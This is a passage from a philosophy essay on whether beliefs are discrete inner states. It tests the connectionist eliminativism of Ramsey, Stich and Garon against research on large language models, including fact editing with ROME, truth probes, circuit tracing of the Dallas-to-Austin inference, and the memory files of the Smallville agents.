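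Still, the test does not assume that each belief has a separate part of the network. The match between a cue and an item involves every input unit, and each item's contribution passes through all the weights. Someone could therefore accept individual efficacy and the improved test while agreeing with Ramsey, Stich and Garon that no particular weight or unit belongs to one belief. This is close to the combination Clark wanted.

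### Causal roles without discrete parts

The two-weight memory supports Egan's objection that the step from "no discrete part" to "no causal role" needs an argument. Egan also thought beliefs could be functionally discrete even if connectionist theory recognized no discrete states that realize them, because propositional modularity is a claim about beliefs as common sense describes them, not as a lower-level theory does. Likewise, nobody expects the data structures of a classical model to be separate pieces of brain tissue.

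This point about parts is convincing, but it can't fully answer the question about Clouseau. Suppose he uses the hotel belief on Monday and the train belief on Tuesday. If every weight and activation were the same on both days, along with everything else about him and his surroundings, it would be hard to say what made one description true on Monday and the other on Tuesday. A defender of beliefs can do without discrete parts but still needs some difference between what happened on the two days, even if that difference is complicated and connectionist theory has no name for it.

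Egan noticed a related gap in classical models. According to Egan, classical theorists had not explained how a derivative belief, one that their models don't store explicitly, could come to play a role in a mental process. Suppose that Clouseau has stored only the sentence that every business in the village is closed for the season. He also believes that the hotel is closed, but he has not stored a sentence with that content. If Egan is right, distributed networks are not the only models with this kind of gap, and if classical theorists can treat it as unfinished work, so can connectionists.

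### Networks that can leave a memory idle

Clouseau can use different beliefs on Monday and Tuesday after hearing the same story only if earlier activity in his network affects later activity. McClelland and Rumelhart thought that some cues to a memory come from outside and others from the results of earlier retrievals, under the control of some plan for searching memory. They did not model the plan. But if Clouseau had been reading a railway timetable before he heard the butler's story on Tuesday, the leftover activity could push the cue toward the train. The hotel item might then contribute 3 on Monday and nothing on Tuesday, with the same weights and the same story.

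Their own simulations show how a cue can select one memory from several stored in the same weights. They trained a module of 24 units on distorted examples of a dog, a cat and a bagel, each with its name. The visual patterns for the dog and the cat were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.5. After training, each name brought back the right visual pattern, with no apparent mixing of the dog's pattern into the cat's. But when the cue was a part of the visual pattern that didn't distinguish the two animals, the module responded with a blend of the two. So the number of memories active at once can depend on the cue, even though every memory uses the same connections.

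Long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs, have a more explicit mechanism for keeping information idle. They process a sequence one step at a time, and each of their memory cells holds a number $c$ that can persist from step to step. Three gates with values between 0 and 1 control the cell:

$$c_t=f_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\,g_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\tanh(c_t)$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old content remains, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new content $g_t$ enters. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the result reaches the rest of the network, as $h_t$. With the forget gate at 1 and the input gate at 0, the cell keeps its content unchanged. If the output gate is at 0, that content has no effect on the rest of the network until the gate opens, which could be ten steps later. Closing a cell's forget gate erases its old content without changing what the other cells hold at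 that moment.

So there is a clear fact about whether a single cell's content was active at a given step. Ramsey and colleagues could not find this distinction between active and inactive contents in Network A. But a cell's content is an activation, which normally lasts only while the network processes one sequence, whereas Clouseau may have believed for months that the hotel was closed. A standing belief would have to be stored in the weights. Gates can also let through the hotel cue and block the train cue, so that context controls which of the items stored in the weights has an effect.

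The design of an LSTM doesn't guarantee that its gates will separate one proposition from another. Training might spread each proposition over hundreds of cells, with all their gates half open, and we would then have the same questions about those cells as about the weights of Network A. A network can learn to make very few errors without storing anything that we could remove by itself.

Hand-built memories show what to look for in a trained network: a change that removes one item and spares the others, and a measure of how much each item contributes on a given occasion. Researchers who edit individual facts in language models look for changes of this kind in networks that nobody designed to allow them. Hand-built memories can't show that trained networks are likely to contain a hidden discrete code, because the person who builds the memories also chooses the cues.

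## Single facts and beliefs inside large language models

Ramsey and colleagues knew every fact they had put into Network A, and the code for each one. Nobody has a full list of the facts in a large language model, which learns them from enormous amounts of text and stores them in codes that no person chose. But researchers can now change single facts in these models, read from their activations whether they treat a statement as true, and trace some of their inferences step by step. This lets us apply the tests for a belief to networks of realistic size.

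Most of these models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state. It updates these states over dozens of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, works on each token's state separately. The layer adds both results to the state. With $h_i^{(l)}$ for the state of token $i$ after layer $l$, and $a$ and $m$ for the contributions of attention and the MLP,

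$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

After the last layer, the final token's state gives a probability for every possible next token. A token's state can depend only on that token and the ones before it.

### Changing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt like "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the researchers leave the model undisturbed and record all its hidden states. In the second, they add random noise to the codes for "Space Needle", so the model usually fails to answer "Seattle". In the third, they keep the noise but restore one of the recorded states, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

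Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the MLPs mattered much more than attention.

Meng and colleagues then tried to rewrite facts there with a method called ROME, for rank-one model editing. It treats one of an MLP's weight matrices, $W$, as a linear memory like the one that held Clouseau's two beliefs. The memory receives a vector $k$, called a key, and returns the value $Wk$. Suppose we want the key for the Space Needle, $k_*$, to return a new value $v_*$ that will make the model say "Paris". ROME changes the matrix to

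$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T,\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

where $C$ records how keys typically overlap, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda$ times the number $k_*^T C^{-1} k$, so an edit leaves another subject alone if that number is close to zero. Clouseau could forget about the train and remember the hotel because the dot product of their cues was zero, and this is the same condition with an allowance for the usual overlaps.

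To test the method, they inserted false facts and checked three things: whether the model now preferred the new answer, whether it also did so when they reworded the prompt, and whether it kept the old answer for similar subjects. If somebody moves the Space Needle to Paris, for example, other buildings in Seattle should stay there. These are the results for 7,500 test cases on GPT-2 XL:

| Method | New answer preferred | Also when reworded | Old answer kept for similar subjects |
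|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME lowered scores on similar subjects by less than three points, while further training on the new fact lowered them sharply. How far a change spreads therefore depends a great deal on how one makes it, as it did when we added "fish have eggs" to Network A by resetting eight weights. This is good evidence that a large trained network can gain a fact and keep nearly all its others, even though they share weights.

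However, a ROME edit is narrower than a change of belief in one respect and broader in another. Meng and colleagues point out that their edits work in only one direction. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits, though by common-sense standards they express one belief. The edits are too broad because ROME's key is computed at the last token of the name, before the model has processed the words that specify which property is in question. The altered memory therefore returns its new value whenever the Space Needle comes up, whether the question is about its city or its height. The value is chosen to change only the city, but this is not guaranteed. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL still gave the physicist Robert Millikan the same field as before, but it also wrote that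 Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine, which was not part of the edit.

### What else changes, and what doesn't

A new belief should bring some others with it. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) cites an example from Meng and colleagues. After they edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, it described a walk to the tower that passed the Brandenburg Gate.

Such successes are not typical. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Roi Cohen and colleagues tested whether thousands of edits also changed related facts. For instance, a model edited to say that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also say that he is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. The editing methods often failed to make these further changes. Stewart Slocum and colleagues checked in *Believe It or Not* (2025) whether an inserted fact affected reasoning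 several steps away, whether it survived being challenged, and whether its activations resembled those of facts the model had learned normally. Edits like ROME's did poorly. Training the model on many invented documents that took the fact for granted often did well, except where the fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world.

A model might have a belief and still miss one of its consequences, just as Henry could believe that his keys are in the refrigerator and still search the bedroom. But if an edit rarely affects anything except the target answer, it looks more like a change to that answer than a change of belief. The more belief-like results came from training on many documents, which is awkward for a defender of discrete beliefs because such training doesn't confine the new fact to one identifiable change in one matrix.

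A successful edit may not show where the original fact was stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. Causal tracing placed many of them outside the layers that editors usually change. ROME still achieved 99% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability at layer 6, its usual target, and over 96% at every other layer they tried except the last. Edits at layer 6 were slightly less successful for facts that seemed to be stored there, with a correlation of −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

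Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, which is closer to what happened to Henry, and the tracing results were hardly more useful. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, someone can edit a fact without finding where the model originally stored it, much as they can paste a correction over a sentence in a book without removing the sentence.

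This weakens the inference from editing to storage, but it doesn't refute functional discreteness, which doesn't require a belief to have its own location. An inserted fact may be more discrete than the facts a model learns in training. The matrix that ROME adds is the product of one column and one row of numbers, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this unusual pattern to identify the edited layer. Anyone who knew the added matrix could subtract it and restore the old weights exactly. Nobody knows of a matrix one could subtract from GPT-J's weights to remove only what the model learned in training about the Space Needle.

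### Probes for truth

Editing doesn't tell us whether a model accepts the statements it stores. Network A had hidden patterns for the statements it rejected as well as for those it accepted. Researchers have tried to find the difference with probes. A probe is a small separate classifier that receives a hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ from the model, but not the text, and has to work out whether the statement was true. A linear probe computes

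$$\Pr(\text{true})=\sigma(\boldsymbol\theta\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)$$

where the weights $\boldsymbol\theta$ pick out a direction in activation space. One trains it on statements labelled true or false and then tests it on others. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a classifier of this sort, with some extra processing steps, that got 94% of a test set right from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. That 2026 survey also points out that a model can give a wrong answer even though its middle layers distinguish the true statement from the false one.

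But a probe may have learned to detect something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two well-known probing methods and found that they failed to generalise in very basic ways. One had been developed on statements without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added statements like "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

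Later work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues suggests a reason. According to Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, they found two relevant directions, a general one, $\mathbf{t}_G$, and one that depends on whether the statement contains a negation, $\mathbf{t}_P$. Let $\tau$ be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let $p$ be 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Leaving out everything else in the hidden state, truth then contributes roughly

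$$\tau\,\mathbf{t}_G+\tau p\,\mathbf{t}_P$$

A probe trained only on affirmative statements tends to learn the sum $\mathbf{t}_G+\mathbf{t}_P$. Its score for a negated statement is $\tau(|\mathbf{t}_G|^2-|\mathbf{t}_P|^2)$. If the two vectors are equally long, the score is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If $\mathbf{t}_P$ is longer, the probe classifies true negated statements as false and false ones as true. So the early probes could fail on negated statements even though the models had a direction for truth that generalised.

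### Four criteria for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for deciding whether a probe has found something like a belief. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the representation should mostly be right about things we expect the model to know. This would be an odd condition on a single belief, since people have many false ones, but it is reasonable for a whole set. We could hardly interpret a foreigner's language if we assumed that most of what she said about the weather and the furniture was false. Accuracy is also too weak by itself, because researchers have to use uncontroversial statements, and the true ones are also the ones that are easy to verify online and that most Westerners believe.

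Coherence requires that the representation respect logic and meaning. If a model represents "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" as true, it should also represent their conjunction as true, in either order, and rewording a statement shouldn't change the result. Coherence can be tested without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows if the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model shouldn't represent it as both even and not even. However, many things besides belief are coherent, including what is true in some imaginary world.

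Herrmann and Levinstein use "uniformity" to mean that the same decoding method should work for cities, numbers and plants. They call this a pragmatic requirement, because a model might track truth in a piecemeal way that would be very hard for us to use. In 2024 they saw weak evidence against uniformity, since the direction for truth seemed to differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

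The remaining criterion, use, requires that the model rely on the representation when it produces its output. A probe's success cannot show this. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that decoding information from activations establishes only a correlation, and that one has to change the activations to find out whether they affect the output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that has to recommend something to take out in the rain. If we push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it then recommends a newspaper, we have evidence that it was using that state.

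Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four criteria to a range of models. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing their activations along the probe's direction reliably changed their behaviour, but their coherence was only moderate. When the researchers trained their probes on varied data, the direction for truth was consistent across subjects. Results were especially good for single attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) had also found that probes on attention heads did better than probes on whole layers.

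A direction for truth clearly improves on cluster trees, because it distinguishes accepting a statement from merely representing it and affects what the model does. But the same direction is common to every statement the model accepts, so it is more like a general mark of acceptance than a particular belief, such as the belief that dogs have fur. The particular content has to come from the rest of the hidden state, which is as short-lived as Network A's patterns. Probes therefore help account for occurrent beliefs, but standing beliefs remain dispositions, as they were for Block and Jackson.

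The four criteria don't fill that gap, because none of them requires that a belief can change while others stay the same, or that a belief can remain inactive. A completely holistic memory could be accurate, coherent, uniform and useful.

### From Dallas to Austin

The Clouseau example requires a memory in which some stored facts contribute to a conclusion and others do not. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced a simple inference of this kind. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". One could reach this answer from two beliefs, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, or from a crude association between Dallas and Austin, without thinking of Texas.

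Their method, circuit tracing, replaces parts of the model with simpler components that imitate them. Like sparse autoencoders, these components have few units active at a time, and many of the units, again called features, are easy to interpret. The researchers then map which features affected which others on a given prompt. Here, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make "Austin" a more likely answer. To check the map, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and put in features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

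So the model did use its representation of Texas to reach the answer. Replacing that representation with one of California also made the model use a different stored fact, about California's capital, which had presumably played no part in the original answer. For this inference, there is a fairly definite answer to whether a particular stored fact played a causal role, a question that Ramsey and colleagues called senseless.

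The map also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. Both routes were active, as when Clouseau thinks about the hotel and the train together. One could measure how much each route contributed by blocking one and leaving the other unchanged, which is the improved version of Clark's test. Meng and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale. They held the MLPs' contributions fixed at their damaged values and found that restoring a state in the lowest layers then no longer brought back the answer. Such experiments are routine on networks but hard to do on people.

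This result doesn't show that language models satisfy individual efficacy in general. The features stand for Texas and for capitals, not for the proposition that Dallas is in Texas. If the model stores that proposition, it does so in whatever weights connect Dallas to Texas, and swapping the Texas features doesn't isolate those weights. Lindsey and colleagues also said that their maps gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In the other cases, there may be no fact about which beliefs were active, or there may be one that nobody has found.

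Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found a cleaner separation between stored and active information, though for facts in a story. In one story, Bob fills a container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and the model has to say what Carla believes is in hers. In a second story, Carla comes first and the drinks are different, so the right answer is tea. The researchers took the hidden state at the last token of the second prompt and put it into the model while it processed the first.

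When they did this after layer 56, the answer changed from coffee to tea in all 80 cases of this kind they tried. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to beer, which was wrong for both stories. At that stage, the state evidently contained something like "the drink mentioned first" rather than the drink itself, and the model then used this to look up the drink in the story it was reading. Both drinks stay available at their own places in the text, and the model retrieves only the relevant one.

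Prakash and colleagues chose stories for which the model had answered correctly, and the beliefs it tracks in them are Bob's and Carla's. The information also disappears when the model moves on to another text, while Clouseau may have known about the hotel for months. But ordinary training can produce an arrangement in which one item stays idle while another is active, so we no longer have to design a gated memory by hand to get one. A language model also avoids one limitation of Network A, because it can treat the same story differently on Monday and Tuesday if different text comes before it.

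### What kind of state is this?

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why finding the features for a concept such as Texas does not establish what a system believes. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even knowing the complete proposition would not tell us whether the system believes it, wants it to be true or is only supposing it for the sake of argument. Chalmers therefore proposes the long-term goal of thought logging, which means keeping a running record of all the important propositional attitudes in a system. The log would need separate entries. Entries for current thoughts could come from activations, but Chalmers locates standing beliefs in the weights, so logging them would require a way to divide up what the weights store, and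 there may be no unique way to do that if the memory is crowded.

He also allows the attitudes in the log to be "generalized" ones that differ from ordinary beliefs and desires. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. This suits engineers, who need a useful description more than a faithful one. But the looser standard also makes the log easier to produce, so a successful log would not by itself show that a system has beliefs as common sense conceives of them.

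Budding argues more specifically that transformers can have tacit knowledge, as the philosopher Martin Davies described it in 1990. Davies placed tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A database that contains the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" has explicit knowledge. A network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs conforms to the rule that animals with pointy ears are cats, but its behaviour may fit a rule about the shape of their pupils equally well. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule only if an internal structure causes it to follow the rule. Davies thought that neural networks could not meet his conditions, but Budding uses the editing of facts as preliminary evidence that some transformers do.

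Causal systematicity, the most demanding of the conditions, requires roughly that a single structure account for all the cases the rule covers. ROME's results for reworded prompts fit this well, because one change to one matrix altered the answer in 96.4% of them. Its results for reversed sentences don't fit, because changing those answers requires another edit. An edit can also override a fact without locating it, so the edited answers may share a common cause even if the original answers did not. The evidence so far supports tacit knowledge of something narrower than a belief, such as what to say about the Space Needle's location when someone mentions the Space Needle first.

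In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world. They collect five conditions from different theories of representation: internal states should carry information, affect behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a selection process. Their main example of the first condition is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes of its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models meet all five conditions, but leave open whether the models' dispositions to act are stable enough to count as beliefs and desires.

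Their case is a strong answer to people who say that a system trained to predict text cannot represent anything else. It is less relevant to Ramsey and colleagues, who denied only that the information networks carry about the world comes in separate pieces. Only the condition about reasoning comes close to addressing that claim, because familiar patterns of reasoning combine some beliefs and leave others out.

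### A test from behaviour

Friedman and Duede think that this style of research relies too heavily on looking inside models. Their example is acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. To be safe, someone planning a building may take it for granted that the costs will be at the top of the estimated range, without believing it. A probe for truth might well fail to distinguish acceptance from belief, since both guide behaviour and have to be fairly coherent. We normally tell them apart by changing the circumstances, because what people accept varies with the practical stakes, while what they believe should vary only with the evidence. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to combine internal methods with careful tests of behaviour in many contexts.

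No single probe could settle whether a language model has propositional modularity, but intervening on a model's internal features can provide evidence that its behaviour alone can't. In Ramsey, Stich and Garon's example, Inspector Clouseau could conclude that the butler is lying either because he believes the village hotel is closed or because he believes the morning train isn't running. His conclusion doesn't show which belief he used. Similarly, when a model names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, the answer doesn't show whether the model first identified the state as Texas. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" tested this by replacing the model's Texas features with California features. The answer changed to Sacramento, which is evidence that the model had used a representation of Texas to reach "Austin".

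In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether one number, a degree of belief, could predict everything a model says and decides about a question. The questions came from three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. Each area had 500 cases, with 16 prompts per case. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet.

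If $z$ is the model's degree of belief in a given case, the probability that it says yes to decision $j$ is

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j=1)=\alpha_j+\beta_j\operatorname{logit}(z)$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(z)=\ln\frac{z}{1-z}$, and $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ belong to the decision, not the case. Suppose that $\alpha_j$ is −1 and $\beta_j$ is 2 for a decision to test a patient for kidney disease. The model will be equally likely to say yes or no when $z$ is about 0.62. If its degree of belief that the patient is ill is 0.8, it will recommend the test about 85% of the time.

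Smolin and Wilder estimated $z$ for each case from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions typically explained 60% to 90% of the variation in those remaining responses. They stayed accurate for kinds of decision and whole areas that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit the formula. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

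Network A was too simple to have a state with this kind of explanatory role. Here a single state explains the language model's statements, recommendations and bets, and the explanation extends to new cases, as it should if the predicates are projectable. However, these beliefs are about a patient or player described in the prompt, and the method cannot show whether a model could lose one of them and keep the others. A holistic network could also pass the test if it behaved consistently enough.

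When Smolin and Wilder let a model reason before asking for its answers, its degree of belief changed as it went on. Two copies of the same network can therefore end up with different degrees of belief about the same patient, although their weights are identical. It then makes more sense to attribute the belief to a particular run of the model, including the text it has produced so far, than to the trained network.

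### Agents that remember in English

Some systems store much of their information outside the network. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent has a file of English sentences that records its observations, plans and goals. A program selects the entries that seem important and relevant and passes them to a language model, which decides what the agent does. One agent started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, then invited the other residents and asked them what they would like to do there.

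Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the best candidate for a belief in such an agent is a sentence in the file. They note that these agents satisfy the language of thought hypothesis, with English as the language. The sentences easily pass most of the tests. Each has a meaning, stays in the file while the agent is doing something else, and can affect its behaviour. Anyone can delete the line about where the party is and leave the line about the guests. The program's records show which lines it gave to the model on any occasion and which it left in the file.

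The file stores beliefs as separate lines, but that doesn't guarantee that they are separate in the agent. A line can be selected and given to the network without affecting its output. To find out whether Clouseau's line about the hotel contributed to his conclusion, we would have to change that line and keep the others, or trace its effects through the network. Both can be difficult, for the reasons given earlier. Deleting a line may also make no difference to the agent's answers, because the network may store the same fact in its weights, as it almost certainly does with the fact that dogs have fur.

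It therefore seems best to attribute the belief that dogs have fur to both the network and the agent, and the belief about the time of the party only to the whole system, because two agents can run on the same network and have different parties in their files. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a man with a failing memory who relies on a notebook as readily as others rely on their brains has beliefs that are partly in the notebook. The argument is even stronger for an agent and its file, since the program consults the file automatically and the agent has no other lasting record of its own past.

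These agents show that a system can depend on a distributed network for nearly all its thinking and still have some fully discrete beliefs. They are not counterexamples to the claim of Ramsey and colleagues, who contrasted connectionist memory with this sort of memory, a file of sentences.

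## Whether common sense needs discrete inner states

The agents in Smallville have discrete beliefs because they store them as separate lines in a file. People may have beliefs without having discrete inner states. Ramsey and colleagues assumed they could not, because they thought common sense is committed to propositional modularity. The argument from holistic storage depends on this whole assumption. The natural kinds argument depends only on the part about meaning, that people who believe the same proposition have something in common that supports generalisations. To reach eliminativism, both arguments also require a step from "common sense is wrong about beliefs" to "beliefs do not exist".

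### Evidence from ordinary explanations

The main evidence for the commitment is how people talk. They find it sensible to say that Henry forgot one thing and nothing else, or that Alice acted on only one of her two reasons for going to the office. They also use the contents of beliefs to generalise, as when they say that English speakers who say "There is a cat in the yard" typically believe that there is a cat in the yard.

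A story by Wilfrid Sellars, retold in *What is Folk Psychology?* (Stich and Ravenscroft 1993), offers some further support. In the story, our ancestors had words only for public objects. Then a genius named Jones noticed that people behave intelligently even when they are silent, and explained this by inner episodes modelled on speech. If people do model beliefs on utterances, they will naturally think of beliefs as discrete, since utterances come one at a time and each has its own meaning and effects. But Sellars invented Jones to show that reports of our own thoughts could be theoretical and mistaken, and the story doesn't show how people suppose that beliefs are stored.

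Talk of losing a single belief is weaker evidence than it seems. People also say that someone has stopped biting his nails but still hums while he works. They count these as two habits, but would not be troubled to learn that the same parts of the brain maintain both. The case of Alice is better evidence because it concerns what happened when she made her decision, not just how we count her desires.

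### Davies on concepts and inference

Davies (1991), in *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought*, gave a more ambitious argument, which starts from what it is to have a concept. Someone who knows that Oscar is a bachelor can infer that Oscar is unmarried, and can make the same inference about Elmer. Davies held that both inferences come from one capacity, mastery of the concept of a bachelor. With the steps that Egan quotes and reconstructs, the argument runs roughly as follows:

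1. On the common-sense view, all of a thinker's inferences about bachelors come from mastery of the concept of a bachelor.
2. This requires causal systematicity: a single inner mechanism must carry out all these inferences.
3. So there must be an inner state that realises the concept and recurs whenever the thinker uses it, much as a word recurs in different sentences.
4. Distributed networks typically have no such recurring states.
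5. So if our minds are distributed networks, we are not thinkers as common sense conceives of them.

Davies supported the fourth step partly with Smolensky's example of coffee. In a distributed network, the patterns for coffee in a cup, coffee in a jar and coffee with sugar resemble one another, but no part is exactly the same in all three.

That is not enough to establish the step. Suppose a network represents coffee in a cup by the activations (3, 1), coffee in a jar by (1, 3) and an empty cup by (1, −1). A later unit that adds the two activations gets 4 for coffee in either container and 0 for the empty cup. If all the network's inferences about coffee go through that unit, a single mechanism carries them out even though the patterns differ. So we have to find out how the later layers use the patterns. Swapping a language model's Texas features for California features gave evidence about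 this for one inference. Davies's condition would require the same mechanism in every inference about Texas.

The argument also has a strange consequence, which Davies took up in *In the armchair, down and out*. Philosophers can work out the first three steps without studying anyone's brain, and I know that I am a thinker without studying mine. It seems to follow that I could discover the structure of my own cognitive machinery from an armchair, which is a good reason to suspect one of the steps.

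Bogdan and Egan both reject the second. Bogdan imagines a thinker that does most of its thinking without symbols but uses written symbols to solve problems in logic. Such a thinker may not exist, but it is conceivable, so the concept of a thinker cannot require a language of thought. He adds that we ordinarily count a person or an animal as a thinker because it deliberates and chooses, and we don't know or care how it does so.

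According to Davies, anyone who finds it obvious that we are thinkers, whatever our brains turn out to be like, is committed to behaviourism, the view that anything that behaves like a thinker is one. He found behaviourism even less attractive than facing up to eliminativism.

### Egan's minimalism

Egan thought this was a false choice, and defended a position between the two that she called minimalism. On this view, people assume that beliefs are inner states with meanings and effects, and they identify these states by rough laws. For example, someone who believes p and comes to believe that if p then q will normally come to believe q. But people assume nothing about how the states are realised. For everyday purposes, beliefs could be discrete computational states, large neural structures or "some sort of mysterious soulstuff".

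Egan's evidence comes partly from developmental psychology. Children have the concepts of belief, desire and intention by the age of six or seven, and are proficient at explaining what people do. Egan found no evidence that they think an inner cause must be a separate structure. Adults seem to be similar. Social psychologists who study how people explain behaviour report that adults treat beliefs and character traits as causes. They may, for instance, explain an athlete's extraordinary efforts by her belief that she is the best at her sport. But Egan found no sign that adults share any view about the underlying mechanisms.

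Minimalism differs from behaviourism because it allows that a system could behave exactly like a person and have no beliefs. Egan's example is a robot whose movements and speech Martians control from a distance. Its behaviour is easy to predict if we treat it as a person, but the beliefs and desires behind it are the Martians'. Similarly, if someone kills while under a hypnotist's control, a court is more likely to regard the hypnotist as the murderer. Egan therefore accepted that folk psychology could be false, for example if most apparent humans were such robots, but she thought that only such "fantastical scenarios" would clearly falsify it.

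This makes common sense too hard to refute. In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up the right one. Nobody controls it while it talks, so it passes Egan's test for autonomy, but most people would deny that it believes what it says. Egan could deny it too, because the machine's stored replies do not interact as beliefs do. That answer would make having beliefs depend on how inner states are organised, as well as on whether behaviour comes from inside.

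The same problem arises for memories with less exotic designs. Egan accepted that Alice may have acted on one desire and not the other. If human memory were so crowded that there was no fact about which item produced a given result, common sense would be wrong about Alice. Minimalism therefore remains tenable if beliefs have no separate parts, but is harder to defend if they have no separate effects.

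Egan's view also weakens an argument for the language of thought. If common sense assumes nothing about cognitive architecture, its success is not evidence that people think in inner sentences.

### Bogdan's dilemma

Bogdan asks how much propositional modularity requires of a cognitive architecture, the basic resources with which a mind forms and processes representations. On a weak reading, it requires only that some architecture or other implement beliefs and desires, as paper transactions implement exchanges of money. Common sense may well be committed to this, but connectionists could never refute such a modest claim. On a strong reading, the architecture itself must consist of discrete, structured symbols. Connectionists could refute this claim, but Bogdan finds no good evidence that common sense is committed to it.

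Introspection doesn't support the strong reading. When Bogdan observes his own spontaneous thinking, he finds loose associations of half-formed ideas, and he jokes that connectionism would "win hands down" if such evidence counted. Attributions of belief don't support it either. We can say that David believes the sand is hot even if David is a small child or a chimpanzee with no language, so we aren't assuming that anything in his head has the structure of our sentence. Similarly, people say both that a woman saw the boat and that she saw that the boat was approaching, but nobody concludes that she has one visual system for objects and another for facts.

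Bogdan also gives an indirect argument, which starts from Jerry Fodor's view that cognitive scientists could explain specialised systems such as vision but had little idea how to explain general thinking. Yet common sense does best at explaining general thinking. If its success depended on correct assumptions about the mind's architecture, ordinary people would know something about the mind that scientists had failed to discover. Bogdan concludes that common sense more likely succeeds because it makes no assumptions about architecture.

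He is probably right about symbols, but there is a reading between the two he considers. A chess set can be made of wood, ivory or software, but nobody could play chess with a set in which moving one piece always moved three others. Similarly, people who explain behaviour by beliefs may assume that whatever implements beliefs preserves the difference between Clouseau's using his belief about the hotel and his using his belief about the train, without assuming anything about symbols. This assumption is not trivial, since some architectures might not preserve that difference. It is also relevant, because people do ask which belief led someone to a conclusion.

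To avoid this, Bogdan would have to deny that such explanations describe what happened in Clouseau's mind, and he seems willing to. He allows that when people assign causal roles to beliefs, they may only be describing behaviour in a way that experience has taught them is useful, without identifying particular causal paths. This saves common sense from connectionism, but it means that "he concluded it because the hotel was closed" explains much less.

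### Explanations by reasons without causes

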